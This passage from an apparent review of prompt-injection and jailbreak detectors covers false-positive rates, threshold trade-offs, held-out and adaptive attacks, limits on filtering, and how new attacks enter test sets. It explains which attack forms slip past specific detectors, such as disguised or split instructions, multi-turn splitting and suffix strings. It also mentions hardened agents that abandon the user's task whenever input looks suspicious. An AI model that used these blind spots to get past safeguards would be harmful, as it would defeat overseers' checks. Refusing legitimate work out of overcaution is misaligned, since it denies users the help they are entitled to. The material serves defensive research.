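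Changing the threshold did not solve this. Shire and Kim trained three types of detector five times each and tried every threshold from 0 to 1. No detector achieved an F1 of at least 0.95 at any threshold while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. In one run, the best detector misclassified 32% of all the difficult harmless prompts with high confidence, scoring them 0.9 or higher.

Adding harmless security prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but many remained on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on prompts resembling the added training data would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

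### How the test changes the ranking

In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested whether the same detector stays best when the attacks and harmless samples change. They trained each detector on 694 prompts, chose its threshold on another 149, and kept that threshold for four test conditions, which they call regimes:

- *Familiar data*: new prompts from the three datasets that supplied the training data
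- *Harmful requests*: requests from HarmBench, mixed with ordinary instructions
- *Hard negatives*: injections, mixed with the harmless sentences from NotInject
- *Standard injections*: a larger set of injections and harmless prompts without deliberate lookalikes

The simplest detector used the frequencies of words and word pairs. Another used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that the researchers trained further for the task. In the table, the first figure in each cell is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts. The second is recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of attacks the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts.

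| Detector | Familiar data | Harmful requests | Hard negatives | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.60; 28% | 0.50; 11% | 0.81; 23% | 0.67; 4% |
| Embeddings | 0.83; 51% | 0.72; 19% | 0.61; 1% | 0.72; 6% |
| RoBERTa | 0.95; 55% | 0.75; 44% | 0.64; 11% | 0.64; 10% |
| DeBERTa | 0.93; 74% | 0.75; 34% | 0.73; 35% | 0.64; 10% |

The word-frequency detector had the lowest macro-F1 on familiar data and harmful requests but the highest on hard negatives. Akinrele and Gowda think the attacks in the hard-negative set contain unusually distinctive wording. When they added explicit checks for suspicious phrases, the detector's macro-F1 on hard negatives fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 23% to 1%. The checks probably matched suspicious words that NotInject places in harmless sentences.

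The ranking also depends on the measure. On standard injections, the embedding detector had a higher macro-F1 than RoBERTa, but RoBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Macro-F1 depends on the detector's threshold, which was chosen on the earlier data and may not suit the new data. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poorly calibrated scores explain much of the difference, but they did not test this.

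They also combined some detectors with hand-written rules that look for signs such as text made to look like a system message. These combinations scored best by a small margin in some conditions. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf tool built on ProtectAI's classifier, had a macro-F1 of 0.72 on standard injections, close to the best result of 0.73. On hard negatives, its macro-F1 fell to 0.45, and it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

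The exact figures are less reliable than the overall finding. The familiar-data test has only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and a 1% rate can't be measured properly. DeBERTa's recall on hard negatives varied widely between training runs. The training data was also small and mixed harmful requests with injections, which call for different judgements. Even so, a developer choosing a detector for an email assistant would learn little from its score on HarmBench requests. The detectors in the table missed at least 90% of standard injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

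### Why published scores are hard to compare

The detector GuardrailAgent compares prompts with stored jailbreaks and summaries of attack research, then checks the model's answer. It can also update itself from attacks its input check missed. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardrailAgent* that it detected 93.1% of jailbreaks from the input alone and 93.9% overall, with an F1 of 95.8%. These figures are for attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, one of three older target models.

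ARBITER is a guard model that writes out the case that a request is safe and the case that it is unsafe before choosing between them. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports results for three versions, each trained on a different dataset and tested on data from the same source. Their F1 scores were 87.2% on AEGIS2.0, 89.1% on WildGuardMix and 82.3% on ToxicChat.

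ARBITER's F1 score is for unsafe prompts only, while GuardrailAgent's 95.8% is a weighted average of the F1 scores for jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The two scores therefore do not show that GuardrailAgent is the better detector.

The harmless samples differ even more. Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on 1,000 harmless prompts generated by ChatGPT, such as a request for a short email asking a professor for more time. Few of these prompts resemble an attack. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of them and Prompt Guard flagged 0.6%, but Li and Liu found that Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the prompts in NotInject.

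The table shows how much the sample affects results for the version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix. The last column shows what each pair of rates would produce if one request in 1,000 were an attack.

| Detector and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent, Chang and colleagues' test | 93.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| ARBITER, XSTest | 97.0% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
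| ARBITER, ToxicChat | 87.9% | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| ARBITER, WildGuardMix | 86.3% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| ARBITER, AEGIS2.0 | 92.2% | 38.5% | 0.2% |

ARBITER's false-positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest is a good result, because some of XSTest's prompts are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Its false-positive rate on AEGIS2.0 is eight times as high. Some of those false alarms may come from differences between the datasets' definitions of "unsafe", since ARBITER was trained on WildGuardMix's labels. The rate on real traffic could be well outside this range.

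About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are unsafe, and ARBITER's precision on that dataset was 56.5%. The 1.7% precision in the table is based on the same recall and false-positive rate, and is lower only because attacks are rarer.

Overlap between training and test data can also raise a score. GuardrailAgent's stored prompts and research summaries covered several of the attack families in its test, so its headline result mostly measures how well it recognises known methods. The version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix had an F1 of 89.1% on that dataset but 68.0% on ToxicChat. Islam and colleagues note that a rival model, GuardReasoner, was trained on data from all three test sources, which makes it hard to compare with a version of ARBITER trained on only one.

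A detector may score low because it is meant to detect something other than what the benchmark tests. In the ARBITER comparison, the larger Prompt Guard 2 has an F1 of only 8.5% on AEGIS2.0, but it is meant to detect explicit overrides rather than harmful requests.

A detector's scores also depend on its threshold. Shire and Kim tested ProtectAI's detector at its default threshold of 0.5 and at 0.002, the value that gave the best F1 on their validation data. A paper could fairly report the results at either threshold, but the lower one raised recall from 85.8% to 91.3% and the false-positive rate on difficult harmless prompts from 21.6% to 32.2%.

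Many tests also score single prompts, although people use chatbots in conversations. Shire and Kim exclude multi-turn conversations, and Jacob and colleagues keep only the first message of each, so neither test covers attacks spread over several messages. False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. A buyer comparing two products should therefore run both on the same sample of their own traffic, including whole conversations, and compare recall at the same false-positive rate.

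### Choosing between stricter and looser thresholds

Akinrele and Gowda describe choosing a threshold as weighing two unequal harms. Suppose lowering a detector's threshold raises its recall from 65% to 95% and its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. In the million requests above, the lower threshold stops 300 more attacks and blocks 8,991 more harmless requests, or about 30 for each extra attack stopped. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 30 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request.

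That condition is easy to meet when a missed attack could help someone build a weapon or leak a company's private files. Attackers can also try again, and even at 95% recall, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of getting at least one past the detector. A strict threshold also does less harm when a flag leads to a second check or a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal.

The case for a looser threshold is strongest when the detector blocks requests without further review. A person can often rephrase a question after a model refuses it, but Shire and Kim point out that a request blocked by an input filter never reaches the model. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At a 1% false-positive rate in the example above, staff would read 11 or 12 alarms for every real attack, and might start dismissing alarms too quickly.

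False alarms affect some users more than others. Security staff routinely write about overriding instructions, stealing data and getting past filters, so a detector that relies on such words will obstruct their work. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist injection on a small set of 61 harmless samples. Models trained with one method, SecAlign, refused 3.3–6.7% of samples that used trigger words in ordinary contexts, but 45–65% of those that also used security terms. A product's average false-positive rate over all users could therefore look acceptable even if the product were nearly useless to a security team.

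Filters that block weapons-related requests cause a related problem for biologists. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need the same facts about a pathogen, so better analysis of the wording does not fully separate them. Very strict filters can block even basic questions, as happened with Claude Fable 5 and questions about protein. Looser thresholds would block less legitimate research, but missing a dangerous request could do far more damage than missing one that makes a chatbot rude. A cascade seems better here than a single blocking threshold.

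Developers can also set thresholds according to the consequences of a mistake. An email assistant might need only weak evidence of an attack to pause before sending a file, but strong evidence to refuse to summarise a message. When a filter automatically blocks ordinary requests, a false-positive rate of 1% seems too high for most large services, since it would block about 10,000 of every million harmless requests.

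Another common proposal is to block prompts with high scores, pass those with low scores and send the rest to a person. That works only if the detector's mistakes fall in the middle range. In the run of Shire and Kim's detector described above, only about 5% of the difficult harmless prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly a third scored above 0.9 and would have been blocked without review.

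## Why fixed filters miss new attack patterns

An attack that differs from the examples developers used to build a detector often scores lower than many ordinary requests, and changing the detector's threshold then does little good. A fixed filter's rules or weights stay the same between updates, so it will keep missing such an attack until its developer notices.

### Five causes of missed attacks

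The most basic cause is that the same request can take many forms. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and only reorganise the information needed to express it. The model can still infer the goal, but a filter trained on particular phrasings may give the new version a low risk score.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how much a prompt's form can affect detection. They tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. They put 850 harmful requests into the form of a published attack, which ends with a string of extra text. On the model Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of the prompts with the extra text and 96.9% without it. On Mistral, it caught nearly all of them either way.

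Training data is a second cause, because it can only include attacks that someone has already collected. A detector can also learn the wrong patterns from it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 17 public datasets, six of which contained only attacks and five only harmless text. One of the harmless datasets consists of Enron emails. A detector could score well on it by learning that text that reads like those emails is harmless, which would be a poor rule for an email assistant.

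Detectors could easily learn such shortcuts, since a program trained to guess which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. But these shortcuts may not explain most of the detectors' mistakes. When Fomin removed 14 features that depended on particular datasets, overall performance hardly changed, because other features made up for them.

A third cause is that a filter may be less capable than the model it protects. Developers keep filters small to save time and money, so the main model may be able to interpret a disguised request that the filter can't. Probes reduce this problem by reading the main model's own activations. They don't remove the other causes, as MTK also reads those activations.

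Making a small filter slightly larger may not help much. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained three sizes of the same classifier and found no consistent improvement with size. But all three were tiny compared with the models behind chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about a guard model hundreds of times larger.

The fourth cause is missing context. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could send the same words. Similarly, a filter that receives only the sentence "forward the invoice to this address" can't tell whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

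Akhi built a dataset to test how detectors handle instructions in context. Some of its documents contain a harmless instruction from one person to another, such as a request to correct a due date, while others contain an instruction meant to hijack the model. Both kinds appear inside and after the quoted document, so position does little to distinguish them. A public detector from the company deepset caught all the attacks in these documents, but it also flagged all 322 harmless versions. It seems to have reacted to the presence of an instruction, regardless of whom it was for.

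Finally, a person can spread a harmful request over several messages that are each acceptable. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) describes how permissible answers can be combined into something impermissible. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting limit. Lowering the limit would catch more of them, but also many ordinary customers. Adding up the deposits works better, and a filter likewise needs access to the whole conversation, or even to several conversations from the same account.

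### Average error and the attacker's choice

A test sample measures how often a detector fails on a particular mixture of attacks. Its overall recall is an average over the attack families in that mixture:

overall recall = sum over all families of (family's share of attacks × recall for that family)

Suppose a test contains 10,000 attacks. A detector catches all 9,900 from the common families and none of the 100 from one rare family. Its recall is 99%, but an attacker who uses only the rare family will get past it every time. The table shows how recall would change as more attackers learned of the weakness, even if the detector stayed the same.

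| Mixture of attacks | Share from the rare family | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| The test sample | 1% | 99% |
| A few attackers have switched | 10% | 90% |
| Half of attackers have switched | 50% | 50% |
| One attacker who knows the weakness | 100% | 0% |

If a filter blocks 99% of the attacks in a test, someone who picked attacks at random from the same mixture would need 100 attempts on average to get one through, and a company might suspend the account before then. But an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse or publish it, so the search has to succeed only once. The 99% figure is a reasonable forecast only while real attacks resemble those in the test, and attackers have good reason to abandon methods that fail.

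Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, which can hide the same problem. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 1 means that every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For example, suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 92 of 100 harmless prompts and lower than the other eight. The AUROC for that family is 0.92, which looks good. But if the developer allows only five false alarms on those 100 prompts, the threshold has to be above the scores of 95 of them, and the detector misses the whole family.

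Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this result. For one attack family on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of attacks when they set its threshold for 5% false positives. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of attacks from the same family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

One study tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, each on four models, against 12 attack families. In 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs, the detector caught less than 20% of the attacks in at least one sizeable family, even though its AUROC on that family was 0.85 or more. The test used only published prompts, so none of the attackers had adapted to the detector.

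MTK's average results also depend heavily on the measure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed it, reported an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly the same average, 0.935, over their 12 families. But when the threshold was set to give 5% false positives on real users' prompts, average recall was 57.0%, and at 1% it was 12.5%.

### Tests on held-out attacks

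Researchers can estimate how a detector will handle a new attack by testing it on attacks kept out of its training data. Several tests from 2026 did this, but they held out quite different things.

Akhi withheld three techniques: disguised text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Fomin withheld one dataset at a time. In *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues withheld categories of goal, such as fraud or misinformation, when they calibrated their detector FrameShield. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which covers injections that wait for a trigger before they take effect, withheld some of the wordings. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which covers attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, withheld each of four attack families in turn.

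| Test | Held out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Akhi | Three techniques | Accuracy of 75.5%, against 100% on a random sample of familiar attacks |
| Fomin | Whole datasets | AUROC of 0.912, against 0.996 on familiar datasets (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Farzam and colleagues, final layer | Goals | Accuracy of 67–79%, against 58–82% on familiar goals (eight models) |
| Farzam and colleagues, selected layer | Goals | Accuracy of 59–83%, against 74–94% on familiar goals (eight models) |
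| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | New wordings of one attack type | 88.0% recall with 4.7% false positives |
| *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* | Attack families that share one goal | 99.98% recall with no false positives |

Akhi's 75.5% is only 9.5 points above the 66.0% that a program would have scored by calling every prompt an attack. The perfect score on familiar attacks also overstates the detector's ability, because 70.1% of the prompts in that sample began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. In repeated runs, the detector caught every attack from the two document-based families in its training data. It caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the disguised text. The three techniques were all new to it, so newness alone doesn't determine how hard an attack is to detect.

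More training data of the same kind did not help, since a quarter of Akhi's data gave about the same accuracy as all of it. But adding 24 examples of disguised and split attacks raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test limited to those attacks and harmless prompts. This is good evidence that the detector had failed because of gaps in its training data.

However, the detector had learned to treat disguise as an attack rather than to recognise harmful intent, because every disguised example in its training data was malicious. In a further test with new kinds of disguise, the 24 examples raised recall from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless disguised prompts that the detector let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

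Tehabsim and colleagues found another possible side effect when they replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples resembling the family it missed. On Llama-3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall fell for the targeted family, and average recall for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

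FrameShield's results are harder to interpret. It is designed to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, or how the prompt presents that goal, and to flag unusual framing. Farzam and colleagues tested two versions on eight models each. Accuracy on the held-out goals rose in seven of the 16 cases and fell in nine, with changes from a gain of 11 percentage points to a loss of 29. Farzam and colleagues describe most of the gaps as small. On average, accuracy fell by less than one point for the version that uses the model's final layer and by nearly eight for the version that uses a specially selected layer.

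For a detector like FrameShield, holding out a goal is probably an easier test than holding out a technique, because a familiar fictional frame still contains the feature FrameShield detects, even when the topic is new. For a guard model that detects forbidden topics, a new goal could be harder. A fair test therefore has to withhold whatever the detector relies on, and a general claim about "unseen attacks" would need tests with both new goals and new techniques.

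The near-perfect result for system-prompt leakage shows that detection can carry over to new families. But all four families had the same narrow goal, so they may have shared signs that the detector could find. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* also reports that its detector separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly when each attack stood alone, but did less well when the attack was part of a longer document, as it would be in practice.

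Fomin's results varied widely by dataset and model. When InjecAgent was held out of training, a detector built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources, and none closed the gap.

DoubtProbe, by Yin and colleagues, prompts a general language model instead of using a classifier trained on attacks. One part turns a request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and checks whether anything important is missing. A request whose purpose is hidden in an unusual structure often loses information in this process. A second part assesses the original request directly, and the system blocks the request if either part flags it.

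The main tests of DoubtProbe compare attack families without holding any out. DoubtProbe cut the attack success rate to zero for several families, but hand-written role-play prompts still succeeded 24.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% without a defence and 42.3% with only the first part of DoubtProbe. Yin and colleagues suggest that role-play prompts are harder to stop because they read as coherent text and lose little when the system rebuilds them. A defence that isn't trained on past attacks can therefore still work better against some attack families than others.

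### When the attacker responds

In a held-out test, the researcher chooses the new attack without trying to make the detector fail, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that the detector misses. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that defences with strong results against static attacks mostly failed against adaptive ones. According to Fomin, this finding covered 12 recent defences.

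Some newer defences have held up better in their developers' own tests. Yin and colleagues ran three adaptive attack programs against DoubtProbe, which succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time. The program with the 10% rate had also supplied prompts for the static test, where 4.9% succeeded without adapting to the defence. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so the size of the increase is unreliable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that MTK still caught 85% of attacks on one model when the attacker knew how the detector worked.

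These results are encouraging, but each developer tested only a few ways of adapting attacks. An attack program that fails may be poorly suited to a new defence. Outside testers with more time and different methods could find weaknesses the developers missed.

### Limits in theory

Two papers argue that some of these failures are unavoidable. In one, Glukhov and colleagues distinguish filters that judge the form of an answer from those that judge its meaning. They argue that judging meaning can be *undecidable*, meaning that no program can judge every possible case correctly, partly because a model follows instructions, including those about how to express its answer. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and limit the possible damage, rather than expect better machine learning to solve it.

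Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a more specific result. For some language models, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The filter uses much less computation than the model.
- The filter's developer can send prompts to the model and study its answers, but the filter can't examine the model's internal workings.
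- Innocent prompts are varied enough for harmful ones to blend in.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computation to open.

The first assumption holds for most input filters. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make little sense, because a developer who could build one could use it in place of the model. They also prove that there is a limit on checking answers when harm is hard to judge, even for filters that use more computation than the model. They note that an output filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

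Neither paper shows that every practical filter fails. Undecidability rules out a filter that is always right, but a filter can make some mistakes and still be useful. Perfect detection of computer viruses is also undecidable, yet antivirus software stops many of them. The theorem about prompts proves only that fast filters fail for some models, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't cover probes, which read the model's activations, or a slow review that uses as much computation as the model.

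Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn into real ones. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by exploiting a type of flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason not to promise that an external filter will stop every attack. But only tests can provide an estimate of how many real attacks a filter will miss, because the theorem doesn't include one.

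### Missing defences

Many attacks succeed without a new technique. FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already used defences against each class. This suggests that a developer whose model fails may need to adopt existing defences more than invent new ones.

FAR.AI's test used software that recombined known techniques, so it was unlikely to discover a new class of attack. The test is strong evidence that old techniques still work against some leading models, but it can't show how rare new ones are. A filter that recognises each technique separately may still miss an unfamiliar combination of them.

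Akhi's results partly support FAR.AI's point, because an attack that is new to one filter may not be new to another. Akhi's own detector caught 18.2% of the 300 disguised attacks, while a public detector from ProtectAI caught all of them. When malicious instructions were planted in documents, Akhi's detector caught them all and ProtectAI's caught 78.9%. On a set of 60 injections written by people, each detector caught fewer than half. The deepset detector, which was trained on other examples from the same collection, caught 98.3%.

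Combining detectors can fill some gaps. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a check that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Across all 12 attack families, it caught only 12–25% of attacks on average at a target of 5% false positives. But on three of the four models, including both Llama models, it caught every attack in the family that MTK almost entirely missed on Llama-3.

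A second detector helps most when it catches the attacks the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If both miss the same family of attacks, 10% still get through, and an attacker who finds that family succeeds every time. Developers gain more from combining checks that rely on different evidence, such as the wording of a request, the model's activations and the finished answer.

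Layered systems have made attacks harder. None of FAR.AI's attacks reliably defeated the strongest safeguards it tested, and it attributes their strength to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A determined attacker might use more resources or search more cleverly, but many others would give up or switch to a weaker model.

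## How new attacks are added to tests and filters

When a developer learns of an attack that its filter misses, it has to block the attack and add it to its tests. Without the test, a later update could let the attack through again unnoticed. Suppose a tester finds a new way to plant the instruction about the invoice, and the email assistant forwards the file. The table shows a complete update in response to that finding.

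| Step | What the developer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receives the tester's report and reproduces the attack | Nobody reports it, or the report reaches the wrong team |
| Check for novelty | Compares it with known techniques | A new wording passes for a new technique |
| Classify | Assigns a category or creates one | The category is too broad to guide a repair |
| Add to the test set | Writes variants and keeps some out of training | The variants all share one phrasing |
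| Update the detector | Adds a rule, a stored example or training data | The detector learns the phrasing instead of the technique |
| Retest | Runs the held-back variants, older attacks and harmless messages | The developer retests only the reported prompt |

A developer facing a serious attack may well block it first and classify it later.

### How developers learn of new attacks

Developers find many attacks themselves. OpenAI used automated red teaming, in which software searches for attacks, on the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. After the search uncovered a new class of prompt injection, the company retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to find such flaws before wide release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had "saturated" the common robustness tests, scoring too well for the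 tests to reveal much more.

After experiments in hijacking AI agents, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, also advises testers to keep expanding shared test frameworks and to adapt their attacks to each new system. New attacks also come from public competitions, such as the one CAISI studied with Gray Swan and AISI.

Some attacks come to light only in live use. Anthropic's self-assessment system, for example, found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to Chang and colleagues, GuardrailAgent, the detector that compares prompts with stored jailbreaks, instead automatically searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers at an interval the operator chooses, and selects datasets partly by their likes and downloads. That should work well for attacks that are already popular, but it will be slow to find one that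 a few people are using quietly.

### Deciding whether an attack is new

A strange-looking prompt may contain a new technique or an old one in new words. In the MLCommons methodology, Maple and colleagues first try to fit it into an existing category by sharpening the category definitions. If it still doesn't fit, they state exactly what distinguishes it from the known families. For example, a hypothetical attack might exploit the limit on how much text a model can process at once, instead of changing the visible wording.

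They then search their collection and other sources for more attacks that use the same trick. If they find some, they add a trial branch to the taxonomy and reclassify the whole collection. They keep the branch only if the new structure explains more than the old one did and still sorts attacks by how they manipulate the prompt. Otherwise they remove it or merge it into an existing branch.

This procedure stops testers from creating a new category for every well-publicised prompt. But Maple and colleagues give no numerical test for "explains more", so two careful teams could reach different decisions. Searching for similar cases could also delay recognition of an attack that is the first of its kind, though testers can still run the attack before they agree on its label.

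Reclassification can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts in a category succeed against a model. If the taxonomy's editors move ten of the successful prompts to a new branch, the category's success rate falls from 20% to 11% (10 of 90), even though the model hasn't changed. Maple and colleagues therefore want new attacks added as new leaves, without relabeling older prompts. Adding a top-level branch could make that rule hard to follow. A benchmark that did move old prompts could publish its rates under both the old and new labels for one release.

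Most attacks reach the MLCommons taxonomy through a systematic search of papers and practitioners' lists. A separate rule covers attacks that become prominent quickly. The security working group can admit one after recording its agreement that at least one of these signals is present:

- Substantial coverage in reputable news or incident reports
- Rapid uptake among practitioners, for instance in vendors' warnings, red-team reports or major open-source projects
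- Explicit interest from an outside body that sets standards or builds benchmarks

The rule lets testers respond to an attack before a paper on it appears. However, publicity is a poor measure of danger, and Maple and colleagues warn that famous jailbreak styles can displace less visible ones from a test. They partly address this by recording the prominent attacks separately from the literature sample.

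### More attacks or more techniques

Developers often harden an agent against prompt injections by running automated attack software, keeping every attack that works and retraining the agent on the collection. But the collection may contain thousands of versions of the same trick, so a bigger one isn't necessarily better. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology published a test of this problem, described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

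Researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They retrained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, then tested both copies against three attacks not used in the retraining.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks where an attack succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
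| Hard tasks hijacked after retraining, under the most successful of the three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because an attack program that finds a working trick tends to reuse it on many tasks. Both programs are meant to produce varied attacks, but they measure variety by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could pass its own check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

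The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, groups successful attacks by technique. If 100 planted emails all pretend to come from the user's manager, each in different words, a check on wording might count 100 different attacks, while PIPETTE would count one technique. PIPETTE gives the attack program an extra reward for a working attack that uses a technique the program hasn't found before, so another email from the "manager" would earn no extra reward.

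PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Agents hardened by standard methods can learn to stop working whenever something looks suspicious, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's task undone.

On AgentDojo, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against two small PIPETTE-trained models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries hijacked up to four of the 40 hard tasks (10%) on the three models tested this way. Without an attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. On AgentDojo's standard set of 97 user tasks, that is a difference of three tasks, which is too small to show that the model improved but suggests that the training did little harm.

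The difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks calls for similar caution. If the two retrained models were equally vulnerable and their results were independent, a gap of at least eight tasks would occur about one time in ten. The researchers saw the same pattern in three of the four setups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had hijacked an unprotected model on them, so the results don't show how often an ordinary task would be hijacked.

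The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of variety, since PISmith and RL-Hammer may differ in other ways that affect training. A cleaner experiment would compare training on two equally large samples of attacks from one program, one repetitive and one varied. PIPETTE's low hijacking rates don't isolate the effect either, because they reflect both the more varied attacks and the training in checking actions.

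The study still gives buyers a good reason to ask a vendor how many techniques it tested, as well as how many attacks. Some attack programs now report how varied their attacks are. *PI-Hunter* (2026) measures the variety of the sources and instructions in the injections it finds. With GPT-5.4-mini on AgentDojo, it scored 0.69 for variety of sources, compared with 0.18 for a baseline, and 0.73 for variety of instructions, compared with 0.21.

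Retesting after an update should also check what kind of attack still works. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a new training method cut attack success rates against Qwen3.6-27B by about a factor of ten. The average successful attack also took more queries (227, up from 109) and cost more ($34.90, up from $5.92). The average costs exclude spending on failed attacks, so they understate what an attacker should expect to pay.

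Many of the remaining attacks presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent did what the attacker wanted and also finished the user's task. A retest that checked only whether the agent finished the user's task would have missed those 75.

### Updating a detector from its own misses

A detector that looks up stored examples can change without retraining. When GuardrailAgent misses a jailbreak in the prompt but recognises the harmful answer, it saves the prompt as a candidate for its collection. The input check may then catch the next similar prompt.

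To measure the effect of this feedback alone, Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent without its usual stored material and gave it prompts from a set of more than 1,400 jailbreaks. Over three runs, the average detection rate at the input rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts.

The improvement depended heavily on the kind of attack. Detection of several attacks built on fixed templates reached nearly 100% after a few examples, because each new prompt closely resembled a stored one. Detection stayed much lower for two attacks in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt. The average of 0.800 therefore reflects how quickly GuardrailAgent learns to recognise attacks that reuse similar prompts, and it would be a poor predictor of how well the system detects an attacker who changes technique every time.

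GuardrailAgent can learn from a jailbreak that its input check misses only if its output check catches it. In a separate test with the collection already filled, the output check caught 15.9% of the successful jailbreaks that had passed the input check. The other 84% would have added nothing to the collection, and the developer would have needed another way to find them.

Chang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.6% for the system with its collection filled in advance, but they report none for the run that relied on feedback alone. There is some reason to expect more false alarms as the collection grows, because GuardrailAgent scores a prompt by its similarity to the three closest stored jailbreaks. Suppose it averages the three similarities and flags anything above 0.70. A harmless prompt with similarities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 averages 0.65 and passes. If the system then stores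 a new jailbreak with a similarity of 0.85 to that prompt, the average rises to 0.73 and the system flags it.

With a scoring rule like this, a new entry can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. Each addition can therefore catch more attacks, but it also risks more false alarms unless the developer raises the threshold or removes old entries.

The reported false alarms fit this explanation. GuardrailAgent flagged a request for a debugging exercise for interns because it resembled a stored prompt about a coding mentor, and a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it resembled a stored prompt about travel planning. If the output check wrongly flagged a harmless answer, the system might store the harmless prompt as a jailbreak and then flag others like it. Someone might provoke such mistakes on purpose. A developer can reduce the risk by reviewing candidate prompts before storing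 them and by testing the system on the same set of harmless prompts after every batch of updates.

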